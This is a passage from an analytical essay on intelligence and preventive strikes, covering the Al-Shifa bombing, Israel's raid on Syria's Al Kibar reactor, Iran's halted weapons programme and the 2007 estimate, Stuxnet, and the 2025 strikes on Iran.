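Other leads connected the plant to bin Laden and Iraq. A former money manager for bin Laden, who had defected to Saudi Arabia, said bin Laden had invested in the plant. Another source said he owned it outright. The plant's general manager lived in a house where bin Laden had once lived. The manager had also spoken by telephone with Iraqi scientists, according to the History News Network, and Clarke and McCarthy describe contacts with people from Iraq's VX programme. But Al-Shifa had a $199,000 contract to supply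 Iraq with veterinary drugs under a UN programme. It never delivered the drugs, which can look suspicious, but the contract would have given it ordinary reasons to call Baghdad.

The United States did not know who owned the plant when it fired the missiles. It learned within three days that the owner was Idris, and anonymous officials then told reporters that he was a front man for bin Laden. Some intelligence sources supported this and a few denied it. The alleged link could not have been a reason for the attack, since nobody in Washington had connected Idris with the plant beforehand.

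Information from Sudan was poor. Republican congressman Whitfield (1998) says in *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*, a speech based largely on *New York Times* reporting, that the CIA had withdrawn its officers from Sudan more than two years earlier. It had then discarded over 100 reports from one source on terrorist threats there because he had made them up.

### Striking on a possibility

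McCarthy had been one of the doubters. Before the strike she told Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options, and that bin Laden's link to it was "rather uncertain" (9/11 Commission, 2004). The Commission also reports that Janet Reno, the attorney general, felt that the "premise kept shifting". The State Department's intelligence bureau, which would dissent from the Iraq estimate four years later, also had strong doubts about the evidence.

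Other officials were far more confident. Two days before the embassy bombings, Clarke's staff wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to VX from a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had independent confirmation, but the Commission concluded that they and Clarke's staff had probably read the same report.

Berger told the Commission that he had made up his mind by imagining that he spared the plant and then learned, two weeks later, that terrorists had used nerve gas in the New York subway. The fear was reasonable, since a Japanese cult had released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and bin Laden reportedly wanted to kill at least 10,000 people. But as an argument for bombing Al-Shifa it has a serious gap, because it works almost equally well whether the probability that the plant was making nerve agent for al-Qaeda was 80% or 8%, and it would cover any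 factory that might be doing so. It also depends on the claim that destroying the plant would have kept the gas out of New York. Clarke said the January after the strike that the United States did not know how much of the chemical the plant had made or where it had gone.

Clinton applied a stricter standard to another target in Sudan, a tannery that officials believed bin Laden owned. He took it off the target list because the missiles would have killed bystanders and hardly hurt bin Laden.

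Sudan denied that the plant had made weapons and let journalists walk through the wreckage. It also circulated a study by Michael Barletta, of the Monterey Institute of International Studies, to other governments through the United Nations, in its *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998). Clinton, Berger and Clarke continued to defend their judgment, citing the soil evidence. By 2004 the Commission had found no independent evidence to support the CIA's assessment. The plant probably did not make nerve agent ingredients, although nobody has explained the positive soil test.

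The Commission thought the weak evidence on Al-Shifa was probably one of several things that later made the government more reluctant to use force against bin Laden. Berger denied feeling constrained. If the Commission was right, a strike meant to prevent a catastrophic attack made it slightly harder to act against bin Laden before he carried out the September 11 attacks.

### The owner goes to court

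Idris said that his company had produced over half of the medicines used in Sudan. He sued for $50 million in compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, which held that the owner of property designated by the president as "enemy war-making property" has no right to be paid for it. A bill to compensate the victims failed in Congress. Idris also sued in the ordinary federal courts for negligence, trespass and defamation. By the time this case reached the full D.C. Circuit, he was no longer asking for money. He wanted the court to declare that the United States had broken international law by refusing to compensate him and that officials had defamed him, and to order those officials to retract their statements.

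In June 2010 all nine judges ruled against Idris. Five of them relied on the "political question" doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to the president and Congress. In their view, a court could not call the attack "mistaken and not justified" without inventing a standard for when military action is justified and guessing what Clinton would have done with better information. The defamation claim failed for the same reason, because deciding whether Idris had ties to bin Laden would mean judging one of the president's stated grounds for the strike. The majority added that it was not endorsing the attack.

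The other four judges thought the claims had no legal basis and would have dismissed them for that reason. Judge Brett Kavanaugh objected that the Supreme Court had never used the political question doctrine to avoid deciding whether the government had broken a statute. Judge Douglas Ginsburg argued that the majority had turned a rule about political questions into one about political decisions, which would protect the president from any case that might reflect badly on him.

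The majority's position is understandable, since few people would want judges to approve targets, but it meant that no American court examined the soil evidence. Congress could have ordered an inquiry and chose not to. The impartial review that Buchanan and Keohane proposed after the Iraq war would have suited this case well, because the main dispute was about chemistry, and experts could have settled much of it by examining the CIA's laboratory records.

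### A reactor without power lines

The Americans had much better evidence about the building in Syria. Officials presented that evidence to reporters seven months after the Israeli attack, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

Analysts had noticed contacts between Syrian officials and people from North Korea's nuclear programme that probably went back to 1997. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria, and they searched satellite pictures and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a place they called Al Kibar. The pictures did not show what the building was for. The Syrians had hidden its shape with thin walls and a false roof, and it had none of the large electrical or ventilation systems that analysts would expect at a reactor.

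In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite pictures to confirm that the interior was this building's. The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel, and vertical tubes for fuel and control rods in an arrangement much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The design was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, the same broad type that France had refused to sell Iraq in the 1970s. Only North Korea had built such a reactor in the previous 35 years.

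The analysts then worked out the building's purpose by elimination. It had no power lines or switching equipment, so it was not meant to produce electricity. They also called it ill-suited to research, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes that they said only that it was less well designed for research than facilities Syria had already made public. They considered whether North Korea might be using Syria to make plutonium for itself, but decided that it was probably just being paid, which left plutonium for a Syrian bomb as the remaining explanation.

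### High confidence and low confidence

The officials said they had told President George W. Bush four things before the strike. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. They had medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build this particular reactor, and their confidence in this rose after the attack. They also believed the reactor was for a weapons programme, but with low confidence.

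One official explained that low confidence did not mean they doubted the building was for weapons. They could see no other reason for Syria to take such an expensive and risky step. But they had not found the rest of a weapons programme. There was no reprocessing plant in the area to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and when a reporter asked about reprocessing, an official agreed that the project "makes no sense without that". The officials also could not say where the uranium fuel would come from, and they had nothing to report about work on a weapon.

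The missing reprocessing plant was a real gap in the evidence, but a fairly weak reason to think the reactor was peaceful. Syria would not have needed to separate plutonium until the reactor had run for some time and the fuel had cooled. It might have planned to build a plant later or send the fuel abroad, or it might have hidden a plant. It might also have been hedging. The evidence mostly rules out an ordinary civilian project. A secret North Korean reactor with no power lines is strong evidence of at least an interest in weapons, compared with an enrichment plant, which many hedgers and some purely civilian states would build.

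An official told the reporters that the practice of separating evidence from assessment came from "lessons learned". He did not name Iraq, but in 2002 American agencies had expressed moderate confidence in a false judgement about its nuclear programme, whereas they now had low confidence in a judgement about Syria that was probably true. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, was less cautious. It said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes and omitted the confidence level, which officials gave to reporters at the briefing.

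### Why Israel bombed it and the United States did not

In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the reactor. Bush answered that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons programme. He knew the building was a reactor, but he also needed to be able to say what it was for, and his analysts had just told him that they had the least evidence for its purpose.

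Bush's officials instead considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable the reactor before it started. This would have given inspectors a chance to see the building while it was still standing. It would also have warned Syria, which could have loaded the fuel and started the reactor during the talks. The Americans thought the reactor was weeks or possibly months from operating, and after early August they could see no construction left that Syria had to finish first.

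Israel regarded any Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, so once it knew that the building was a plutonium reactor, it did not need a separate finding about a bomb. Begin had announced this policy after Osirak. It avoids the hardest intelligence problem, because photographs can identify a reactor but seldom reveal a government's plans for it. It also allows an attack on a state that has not decided to build a weapon and perhaps never would. The secrecy of Al Kibar made that risk smaller than at Osirak, which Iraq had declared.

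The briefers said that Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light". The two governments had shared intelligence, but the briefers said the United States did not help with targeting.

Both governments could argue from timing. Syria was still some way from having any plutonium, let alone a weapon, so a Syrian nuclear attack was not close. But the reactor held no fuel yet, and Israel would soon have lost the chance to destroy it without scattering radioactive material near the Euphrates. A lawyer who measures imminence by the last window of opportunity would find this a stronger case than Osirak, though one who asks whether an attack is near would reject both.

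### Why so few governments objected

The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid within two weeks, but it passed no such resolution after Al Kibar, and few governments protested. The main reason seems to be that none of the governments involved wanted to say what had happened. Israel did not acknowledge the strike. Syria insisted that it had no secret nuclear facility, so it could not easily complain that Israel had bombed one. The United States kept quiet for seven months because it feared publicity would push Syria into retaliating. The Washington Times (2008) reported that officials had wanted to give Syria "breathing room".

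Other governments therefore had little to react to at first. The evidence the Americans later published showed that Syria had been hiding a reactor from inspectors, which made Syria a much less sympathetic victim than Iraq had been. Other governments' silence is poor evidence that they had come to accept preventive strikes, because they may have disliked the raid and still been glad that the reactor was gone.

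### What the inspectors could still find out

Within weeks of the attack, Syria began removing equipment at night and under tarpaulins. On 10 October 2007 it blew up what remained of the building, and it later buried the debris and built a new structure on top. The American officials took this as more evidence of guilt. Such concealment would have been odd if the building had been harmless, but a state that had been hedging would have had the same reason to hide it.

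They said that Syria was preparing a pipeline from the site to a nearby water-treatment plant, probably as a cover story. They may have read too much into this. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) uses satellite pictures to show that the treatment plant was well established by 2004, so the pipeline might also have had a practical use. This does little to weaken the case that the building was a reactor, because that case depended mainly on the photographs of the building's interior.

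Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, promised in April 2008 to investigate. He said Syria had been obliged to tell the agency when it planned and built any nuclear facility, VOA reported. Syria let inspectors visit Al Kibar once, that June, and then refused to let them return. It also kept them away from other sites they wanted to see. One was at Al Hasakah, where some of the suspicion came from an unconfirmed Kuwaiti press report about a secret enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2011).

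In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor and that Syria should have declared it. In June its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The agency agreed with the American judgement about what the building was, but did not conclude that Syria had been trying to make a weapon. Syria's demolition work had left inspectors little chance of finding out.

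Syria did not rebuild the reactor. In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, seized much of the surrounding province, and defenders of the raid have often asked what would have happened if a working reactor had been there. That is a fair argument for the result, but nobody planning the raid in 2007 could have foreseen it. The target was also unusually convenient. It was a single unfinished building above ground in a desert, and Syria preferred to bury it rather than retaliate. David Makovsky, an American analyst of Israeli policy, warned in an interview with Jacob Hale Russell against counting on the same success in Iran.

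## Iran, 2003–2012: a halted weapons effort and sabotage of the centrifuges

Iran had both an enrichment industry, which it called civilian, and a secret project to design and build bombs, whereas in Syria American analysts found a reactor but no weapons programme. Iran stopped most of the secret project in late 2003 and later resumed building centrifuges. In 2007 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons work, which made it much harder for the United States to justify an attack. By then someone, almost certainly the United States and Israel, was preparing to sabotage the centrifuges with a computer worm.

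The controversy began in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. An opinion article from PBS (2011) defends Iran's silence about building Natanz, fairly noting that Iran had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. But inspectors soon learned that Iran had also violated its safeguards agreement by experimenting with undeclared nuclear material, in some cases since around 1980.

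In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The next month the IAEA reported "no evidence" that Iran's undeclared nuclear work was related to a weapons programme, according to Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a case study that the CIA commissioned. Iran did have a weapons programme and was closing it down at about that time.

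### The AMAD project

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran the programme, called the AMAD Plan, under Iran's Defence Ministry from about 1999 until late 2003. Outsiders learned about it mainly from documents that Iran called forgeries.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes the first large set of documents, more than a thousand pages that one government supplied and the agency learned of in 2005. The documents described a project to process uranium outside safeguards, work on high explosives and fast detonators, and studies of how to fit a new payload into the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile. Taken separately, the uranium and explosives work could have had other purposes. As late as May 2008, the agency could not show Iran that the uranium and missile projects were connected. It later saw documents that linked them, which made an innocent explanation much less likely.

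Iran replied in 2008 with a 117-page rebuttal that dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents, but confirmed some of the people, places and organisations named in them. Forgery was a reasonable worry so soon after the Niger papers. The agency therefore compared the documents with information from more than ten governments, its own satellite pictures, and interviews with people who had been involved. It also met a foreign weapons expert who had worked in Iran, ostensibly on making tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. It judged the information "overall, credible". Governments share intelligence, so what they supplied may not all have been independent, but the agency had checked some details itself.

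The agency finished its inquiry in 2015, after Iran had signed the nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. Iran still denied that AMAD had existed. It said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and gave inspectors a list of five accidents. These had happened at the wrong time to explain the work and had nothing to do with the detonators. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator either.

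Inspectors suspected that Iran had tested explosives in a large steel chamber in a building at Parchin, a military site. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the agency's samples contained no trace of those chemicals. Inspectors could not tell from the samples what had happened there instead. Since they first asked to visit in February 2012, Iran had renovated the building, demolished five structures nearby and scraped away the soil.

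The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and did some uncoordinated work afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009. The agency found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. It also thought that Iran had never gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some of the necessary skills.

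### The archive

In April 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files of AMAD's records from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel estimated that this was a fifth of the archive. A group from Harvard went to Israel to see a selection. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) report that Iran had an approved and budgeted plan to make five 10-kiloton weapons and carry out an underground test. At least one document indicated that a committee including the then president, Mohammad Khatami, had approved the decision. Hassan Rouhani, who was president when Iran signed the 2015 agreement, was also on the committee.

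They also say the IAEA was wrong about how far Iran had got. By late 2003 Iran appeared to have finished a weapon design and to be preparing to manufacture it. It had dug a tunnel at Parchin for making the uranium parts. Israel and the United States had known about the tunnel for years without realising it was for nuclear work. Iran's main problem was that it had hardly any centrifuges running, so it had no material to put in the weapons.

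The Harvard group had no experts in authenticating documents and nobody who could read Farsi. Israel chose most of what the group saw, and the group could not rule out that the archive also held evidence in Iran's favour. Iran said it was "laughably absurd" to think it would leave such papers in a warehouse. The group still found the archive convincing because it was so detailed and agreed so well with what was already public.

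A plan for five bombs, with a budget, is unusually good evidence of intent, and shows much more about purpose than a power line or a purchase order does. But it concerns the years 1999 to 2003. The documents largely end in the mid-2000s and, according to Arnold and colleagues, do not show what Iran's leaders wanted after that.

### The 2007 estimate, judgement by judgement

In May 2005 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran "currently is determined to develop nuclear weapons". By June 2007 they had almost finished a new estimate with much the same conclusion. When new intelligence began to arrive, the analysts delayed the estimate for months while they checked whether Iran had planted the information, and they added an annex on other ways to interpret it. After Iraq, the agencies also had to formally review how reliable their sources were. The estimate they finished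 in November ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes.

The key judgements, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2007) published on 3 December, came with different confidence levels:

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until autumn 2003, Iranian military bodies were developing nuclear weapons under government direction | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, primarily because of international scrutiny and pressure | High |
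| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon at some time between 2010 and 2015 | Moderate |
| Iran would probably use secret plants to make it | Moderate |
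| Iran had probably imported at least some weapons-usable material, though not enough for a weapon | Low for the import, moderate to high for the amount |

The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran probably could not make enough uranium for a weapon before 2013.

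The agencies did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons, whether it would maintain the halt indefinitely, or whether it had already set conditions for restarting. They thought it would be hard to persuade Iran's leaders to give up the eventual development of a weapon, and that any decision to give it up would be "inherently reversible".

The analysts were understandably more confident about 2003 than about 2007. When a government closes a large project, people hold meetings, move offices and complain, and an intelligence service may hear about it. If the programme stays closed, there is nothing to overhear, but a well-hidden restart might look the same, and the agencies were not sure they would detect one quickly.

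### The footnote

The estimate's first sentence stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined this as weapon design, weaponisation and secret work on converting and enriching uranium, but not the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared. Under this definition, Iran could install thousands of centrifuges at Natanz without having a weapons programme.

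The definition had some logic. Weapon design was the part of Iran's work with the least plausible civilian purpose, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment under safeguards. An analyst who counted Natanz as part of a weapons programme would have been assuming that Iran intended to use it for weapons, which was the question at issue.

But enriching uranium takes longer than the remaining steps, and Natanz would give Iran experience it could use in a secret plant. The agencies had not changed their view of when Iran could have enough material for a bomb. Treverton thinks their biggest failure was not explaining in the key judgements that the supply of material, rather than weapon design, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. The UN Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching, and the Bush administration was campaigning for more sanctions. Both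 saw enrichment as the main problem, and the footnote had left it out.

John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, asked why the agencies had opened the estimate with the halt if they did not consider it their most important finding. They did so because their new rules required them to point out changed judgements, and because they expected only officials who knew the subject to read it. Congress had asked for an unclassified summary, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time, but the agency heads had decided not to release one. Bush overruled them within days, partly because he expected a leak. Officials had no time to rewrite the text for the public, and they feared that changing it would look like manipulation.

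Phillips (2008) argued in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that publishing the estimate had set back American efforts to contain Iran. Other critics suspected the analysts of trying to influence policy. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, defended them, saying he had spent several afternoons challenging two of the main authors to prove their case, "and they did". Israel disagreed with the finding itself. Ehud Barak, its defence minister, accepted that Iran had apparently stopped for a time in 2003 but thought it had since resumed.

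### Less room for a strike

Some members of Congress had asked for the estimate because they feared that Bush was preparing for war with Iran. Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate limited his military options, because he could not explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. He had told Israel much the same about Syria a few months earlier. Even without the estimate, he might not have attacked Iran, since American troops were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

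The estimate also made diplomacy harder. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called it a "great victory", and Bush complained that European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions had faded, although the agencies had concluded that international pressure worked. The Security Council nevertheless passed further resolutions against Iran in 2008 and 2010.

### Why Iran stopped, and how completely

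The agencies attributed the halt mainly to the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, pointed out that the United States had also just invaded Iran's neighbour Iraq. Governments later told the IAEA that senior Iranian officials had ordered the halt because of growing concern about security in Iraq and neighbouring countries, which gives Kissinger some support. If he was right, the invasion of Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons programme, helped to frighten Iran into halting its weapons work.

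Arnold and colleagues list other possible reasons for the halt. Inspectors had arrived at Natanz, talks with the Europeans were beginning, and members of the Pakistani-led black-market network that had supplied Iran were giving its secrets to the Americans. They also ask why a government that feared invasion did not hurry to finish a bomb. The reason may be that Iran lacked the centrifuges to finish one in time. But if Iran halted the work mainly because it feared the American army, the halt might last only as long as the fear. Critics of the estimate were already asking in 2008 how much Iran could fear an army bogged down in two wars.

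The halt was also less complete than the estimate's first sentence implied. According to the archive, AMAD's leaders closed the large facilities but decided in a series of meetings to continue some research. They would keep secret any work that had no civilian explanation and do the rest openly. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had been right to be less sure that everything had stopped.

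In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. The agency says Iran declared it only after others had revealed it. Iran first said the plant would enrich uranium to 5% in about 3,000 centrifuges, then added research as a purpose, and in 2011 changed the purpose to producing uranium enriched to 20%. The estimate's definition fits Fordow poorly. It counted secret enrichment work as part of a weapons programme and declared enrichment as civil, so the plant changed category when Iran declared it.

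Treverton wrote in 2013, before Israel took the archive, that the main finding had held up. Senior American officials repeated it for years. In January 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, but that he did not know whether it would ever decide to build them. This is a fair description of hedging. The archive supports the finding that Iran stopped its large-scale weapons effort in 2003, but not the impression that it stopped all weapons work. Whether a small group was again working on weapons became an urgent question in 2025, in the dispute over what Israel called the Special Progress Group.

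### A worm at Natanz

While officials argued about the estimate, more covert preventive action was under way. Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz through their control systems. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that an early version was apparently active by late 2007. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, after it had spread far beyond the plant. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it in an operation that began under Bush in 2006. Neither government has acknowledged this.

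Sabotage appealed to a government that could not justify an air raid. It required no pilots, it was unlikely to kill anyone, and the attacker could deny it. Iran could repair the damage without admitting much or having to retaliate. Some writers now see sabotage as a way to stop a rival's AI project.

Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many centrifuges the worm destroyed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges often broke without sabotage, and Zetter (2011) reports that Iran normally replaced up to 10% of them a year, or about 800 of the 8,700 then installed. But within a few months, IAEA cameras had recorded workers replacing 1,000 to 2,000, by inspectors' later estimate. Ahmadinejad admitted that software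 had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, and the head of Iran's atomic agency said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites.

This is fairly strong evidence that the worm did damage, though Albright and colleagues presented the worm only as a possible cause of the breakages. Some of the machines would have failed anyway.

### How much time did it gain?

Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. The loss of centrifuges alone cannot explain a delay that long. Suppose that Iran lost 1,000 of 9,000 equally productive machines and needed six months to replace them all. Its output would have fallen by about 11% for half a year, equivalent to losing about three weeks of production. The worm could have caused a delay of a year or more only if it also made Iran run the plant cautiously, use up scarce parts,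 or put off installing new machines while its engineers looked for the fault. These effects are possible but hard to measure from outside.

Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of a serious delay was circumstantial and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attack. She thought the worm might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix. Production figures in the IAEA's 2011 report give her some support. Iran made 3,135 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride between February 2007 and mid-October 2010, an average of about 70 kg a month. Over the next year it made about 140 kg a month. In February 2010, around the time it was replacing the broken centrifuges, it also began enriching uranium to nearly 20%.

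These figures rule out lasting damage to the plant, but the worm could still have caused a delay. The earlier average includes the slow months when Iran was first installing machines, and production might have grown faster without the worm. Albright and his colleagues emphasised that the centrifuges had been performing poorly for an extended period, as one would expect if the worm was holding production back.

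Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, also thought in 2013 that the effect had been modest. He argued that such sabotage favours powerful states because it needs a great deal of skill and preparation. It also depends on secrecy. Destroying thousands of machines at once would have made Iran look for a saboteur immediately, while Iran could keep replacing machines that broke a few at a time. An air raid would have done far more damage, but it would also have given Iran a public reason to retaliate and perhaps to resume building a bomb. Iran did not openly decide to build one after Stuxnet, which is a real advantage over Osirak even if the worm gained only a few months.

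### Use of force or armed attack?

The Tallinn Manual is a study by a group of international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations. Its lead author, Michael Schmitt, told The Washington Times (2013) that they had agreed unanimously Stuxnet was an "act of force". The group regarded any cyber operation that injures people or damages objects as a use of force, and Stuxnet had broken centrifuges.

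The experts disagreed about whether the damage was severe enough to make Stuxnet an armed attack as well, which would have given Iran a right under Article 51 to use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. If it was not an armed attack, it was still an unlawful use of force unless the attackers had a legal justification, but Iran could not lawfully have responded with armed force. A government planning sabotage therefore cannot be certain that its target will have no legal right to respond with force.

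The manual is not law. Its successor, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, stresses that it expresses only the opinions of the experts who wrote it. Some governments have since published their own views. Australia also considers the damage an operation could reasonably be expected to cause, in a position that NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) reprints in *Use of force*.

The attackers would have had trouble claiming self-defence. Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and they could not have done so without admitting responsibility for a secret operation. The United States would also have had to explain what imminent attack it was preventing, because its intelligence agencies had publicly judged that Iran had stopped trying to build a bomb and would probably need until at least 2010 to enrich enough uranium for one.

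## Iran, June 2025: one body of evidence, two assessments

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, its missile sites, and many of its senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, the underground plant at Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel said Iran was nearing a "point of no return" on its way to a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies, which had much the same information, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

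In 2025 the American and Israeli intelligence services accepted most of the same facts about Iran, unlike the American analysts who had disagreed in 2002 about what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for. The services disagreed about whether Iran was moving towards a decision to build a bomb, and whether it was safe to wait until it had decided.

### The uranium

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments the next year and had stopped applying the agreement altogether by February 2021. IAEA inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium at Iran's declared plants, but they no longer had daily access on request to Natanz and Fordow. They also no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

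The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, reports that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 17 May, up from 274.8 kg on 8 February. A quarter before that, it had 182 kg, according to Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). The stock was growing faster because in December 2024 Iran had started feeding some centrifuges at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. This raised production of 60% uranium there to more than 34 kg a month.

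Each kilogram of this material contained about 0.6 kg of uranium-235, so the May stock contained about 245 kg. That was nearly ten significant quantities, an IAEA unit equal here to 25 kg, up from about six and a half in February. Iran was adding roughly one a month.

Nobody in Washington or Jerusalem disputed these figures, or that Iran could turn the stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a week. According to Just Security's *Why War?*, General Michael Kurilla, who led American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate on 10 June that Iran could produce enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks.

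Iran told the IAEA that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit enriching uranium to 60% and that inspectors were monitoring its stock. Both points were largely correct, but Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to that level. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union told Iran's foreign minister that the programme "largely exceeds any credible civilian purpose".

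The stock is good evidence that Iran wanted more than reactor fuel, but much weaker evidence that it had decided to build a bomb, because a hedging state would also want a short breakout time. Iran also kept the uranium in declared plants, where inspectors could weigh it and publish the result. This makes more sense if Iran wanted other governments to know how close it was to a bomb than if it was about to build one in secret, although it could have been planning to do so later.

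### The scientists

The dispute was mainly about a small group of scientists. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* describes Israel's case, based on a source who knew the material. About six years earlier, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of Iran's AMAD weapons project, had overseen the creation of a secret "Special Progress Group" to make weaponisation quicker if Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ever ordered a bomb. Israel assassinated Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, but said the group stepped up its research at the end of 2024. By then Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah.

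Two claims in the dossier were new even to David Albright, the former weapons inspector. One was that the scientists had hidden some nuclear material from the IAEA. The other was that they were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force. Israel believed that the commanders would learn the secret for the first time at this meeting, and that the two groups would then start planning how to fit a nuclear warhead to a missile.

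Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that American officials also reviewed new intelligence on Iranian scientists in 2024. The officials concluded that the scientists were returning to suspended weapons research, looking for a quicker route to a crude bomb. That July, the director of national intelligence omitted from a report to Congress the usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. The Biden administration asked Iran about the scientists' activities, but the work continued.

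Israeli officials thought the scientists were studying plastic explosives, neutron radiation and multi-point detonation, which sets off the explosives around a core at many points at once. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said there was never a "smoking gun" to show they had made new advances in the forbidden parts of this work. But he found it hard to explain the research as purely civilian, and thought Khamenei "probably knew" about it.

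Research on detonators reveals far more about intent than an enrichment plant does. But by Israel's own account, the group was preparing for an order that Khamenei had not given and might never give, which is almost the definition of hedging. The evidence supports both the Israeli view that Iran was shortening the time it would need to build a weapon and the American view that it had not decided to build one.

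The planned meeting would have been the best evidence that Iran had gone beyond hedging, since scientists doing exploratory research have little reason to share such a secret with missile commanders. However, it had not taken place when the war began, so Israel was inferring its purpose from who was expected to attend. Iran might also have wanted a deliverable weapon as part of its hedge, which would have required consulting the missile force at some stage. The claim about hidden material is difficult to judge because the dossier did not make clear how far Iran had enriched it. Natural uranium would be useful for testing a dummy weapon but could not fuel a bomb.

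### What Khamenei had decided

On 25 March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that the intelligence agencies "continue to assess" that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised the programme he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She added that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons in public after decades of taboo, which had probably emboldened those who wanted a bomb. According to the written assessment, which the Iran Times reprinted, pressure on Khamenei to restart the programme had probably grown.

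Someone whom Israeli officials had briefed told Shih and colleagues that the officials agreed with her on the main point and still believed Khamenei had not ordered a weapon. A senior Israeli official described the difference between the two services as "tactical and not substantial". Richard Nephew, who had negotiated with Iran for President Obama, thought the real division was between the intelligence services and the politicians, who interpreted the services' findings more alarmingly. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, notes that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

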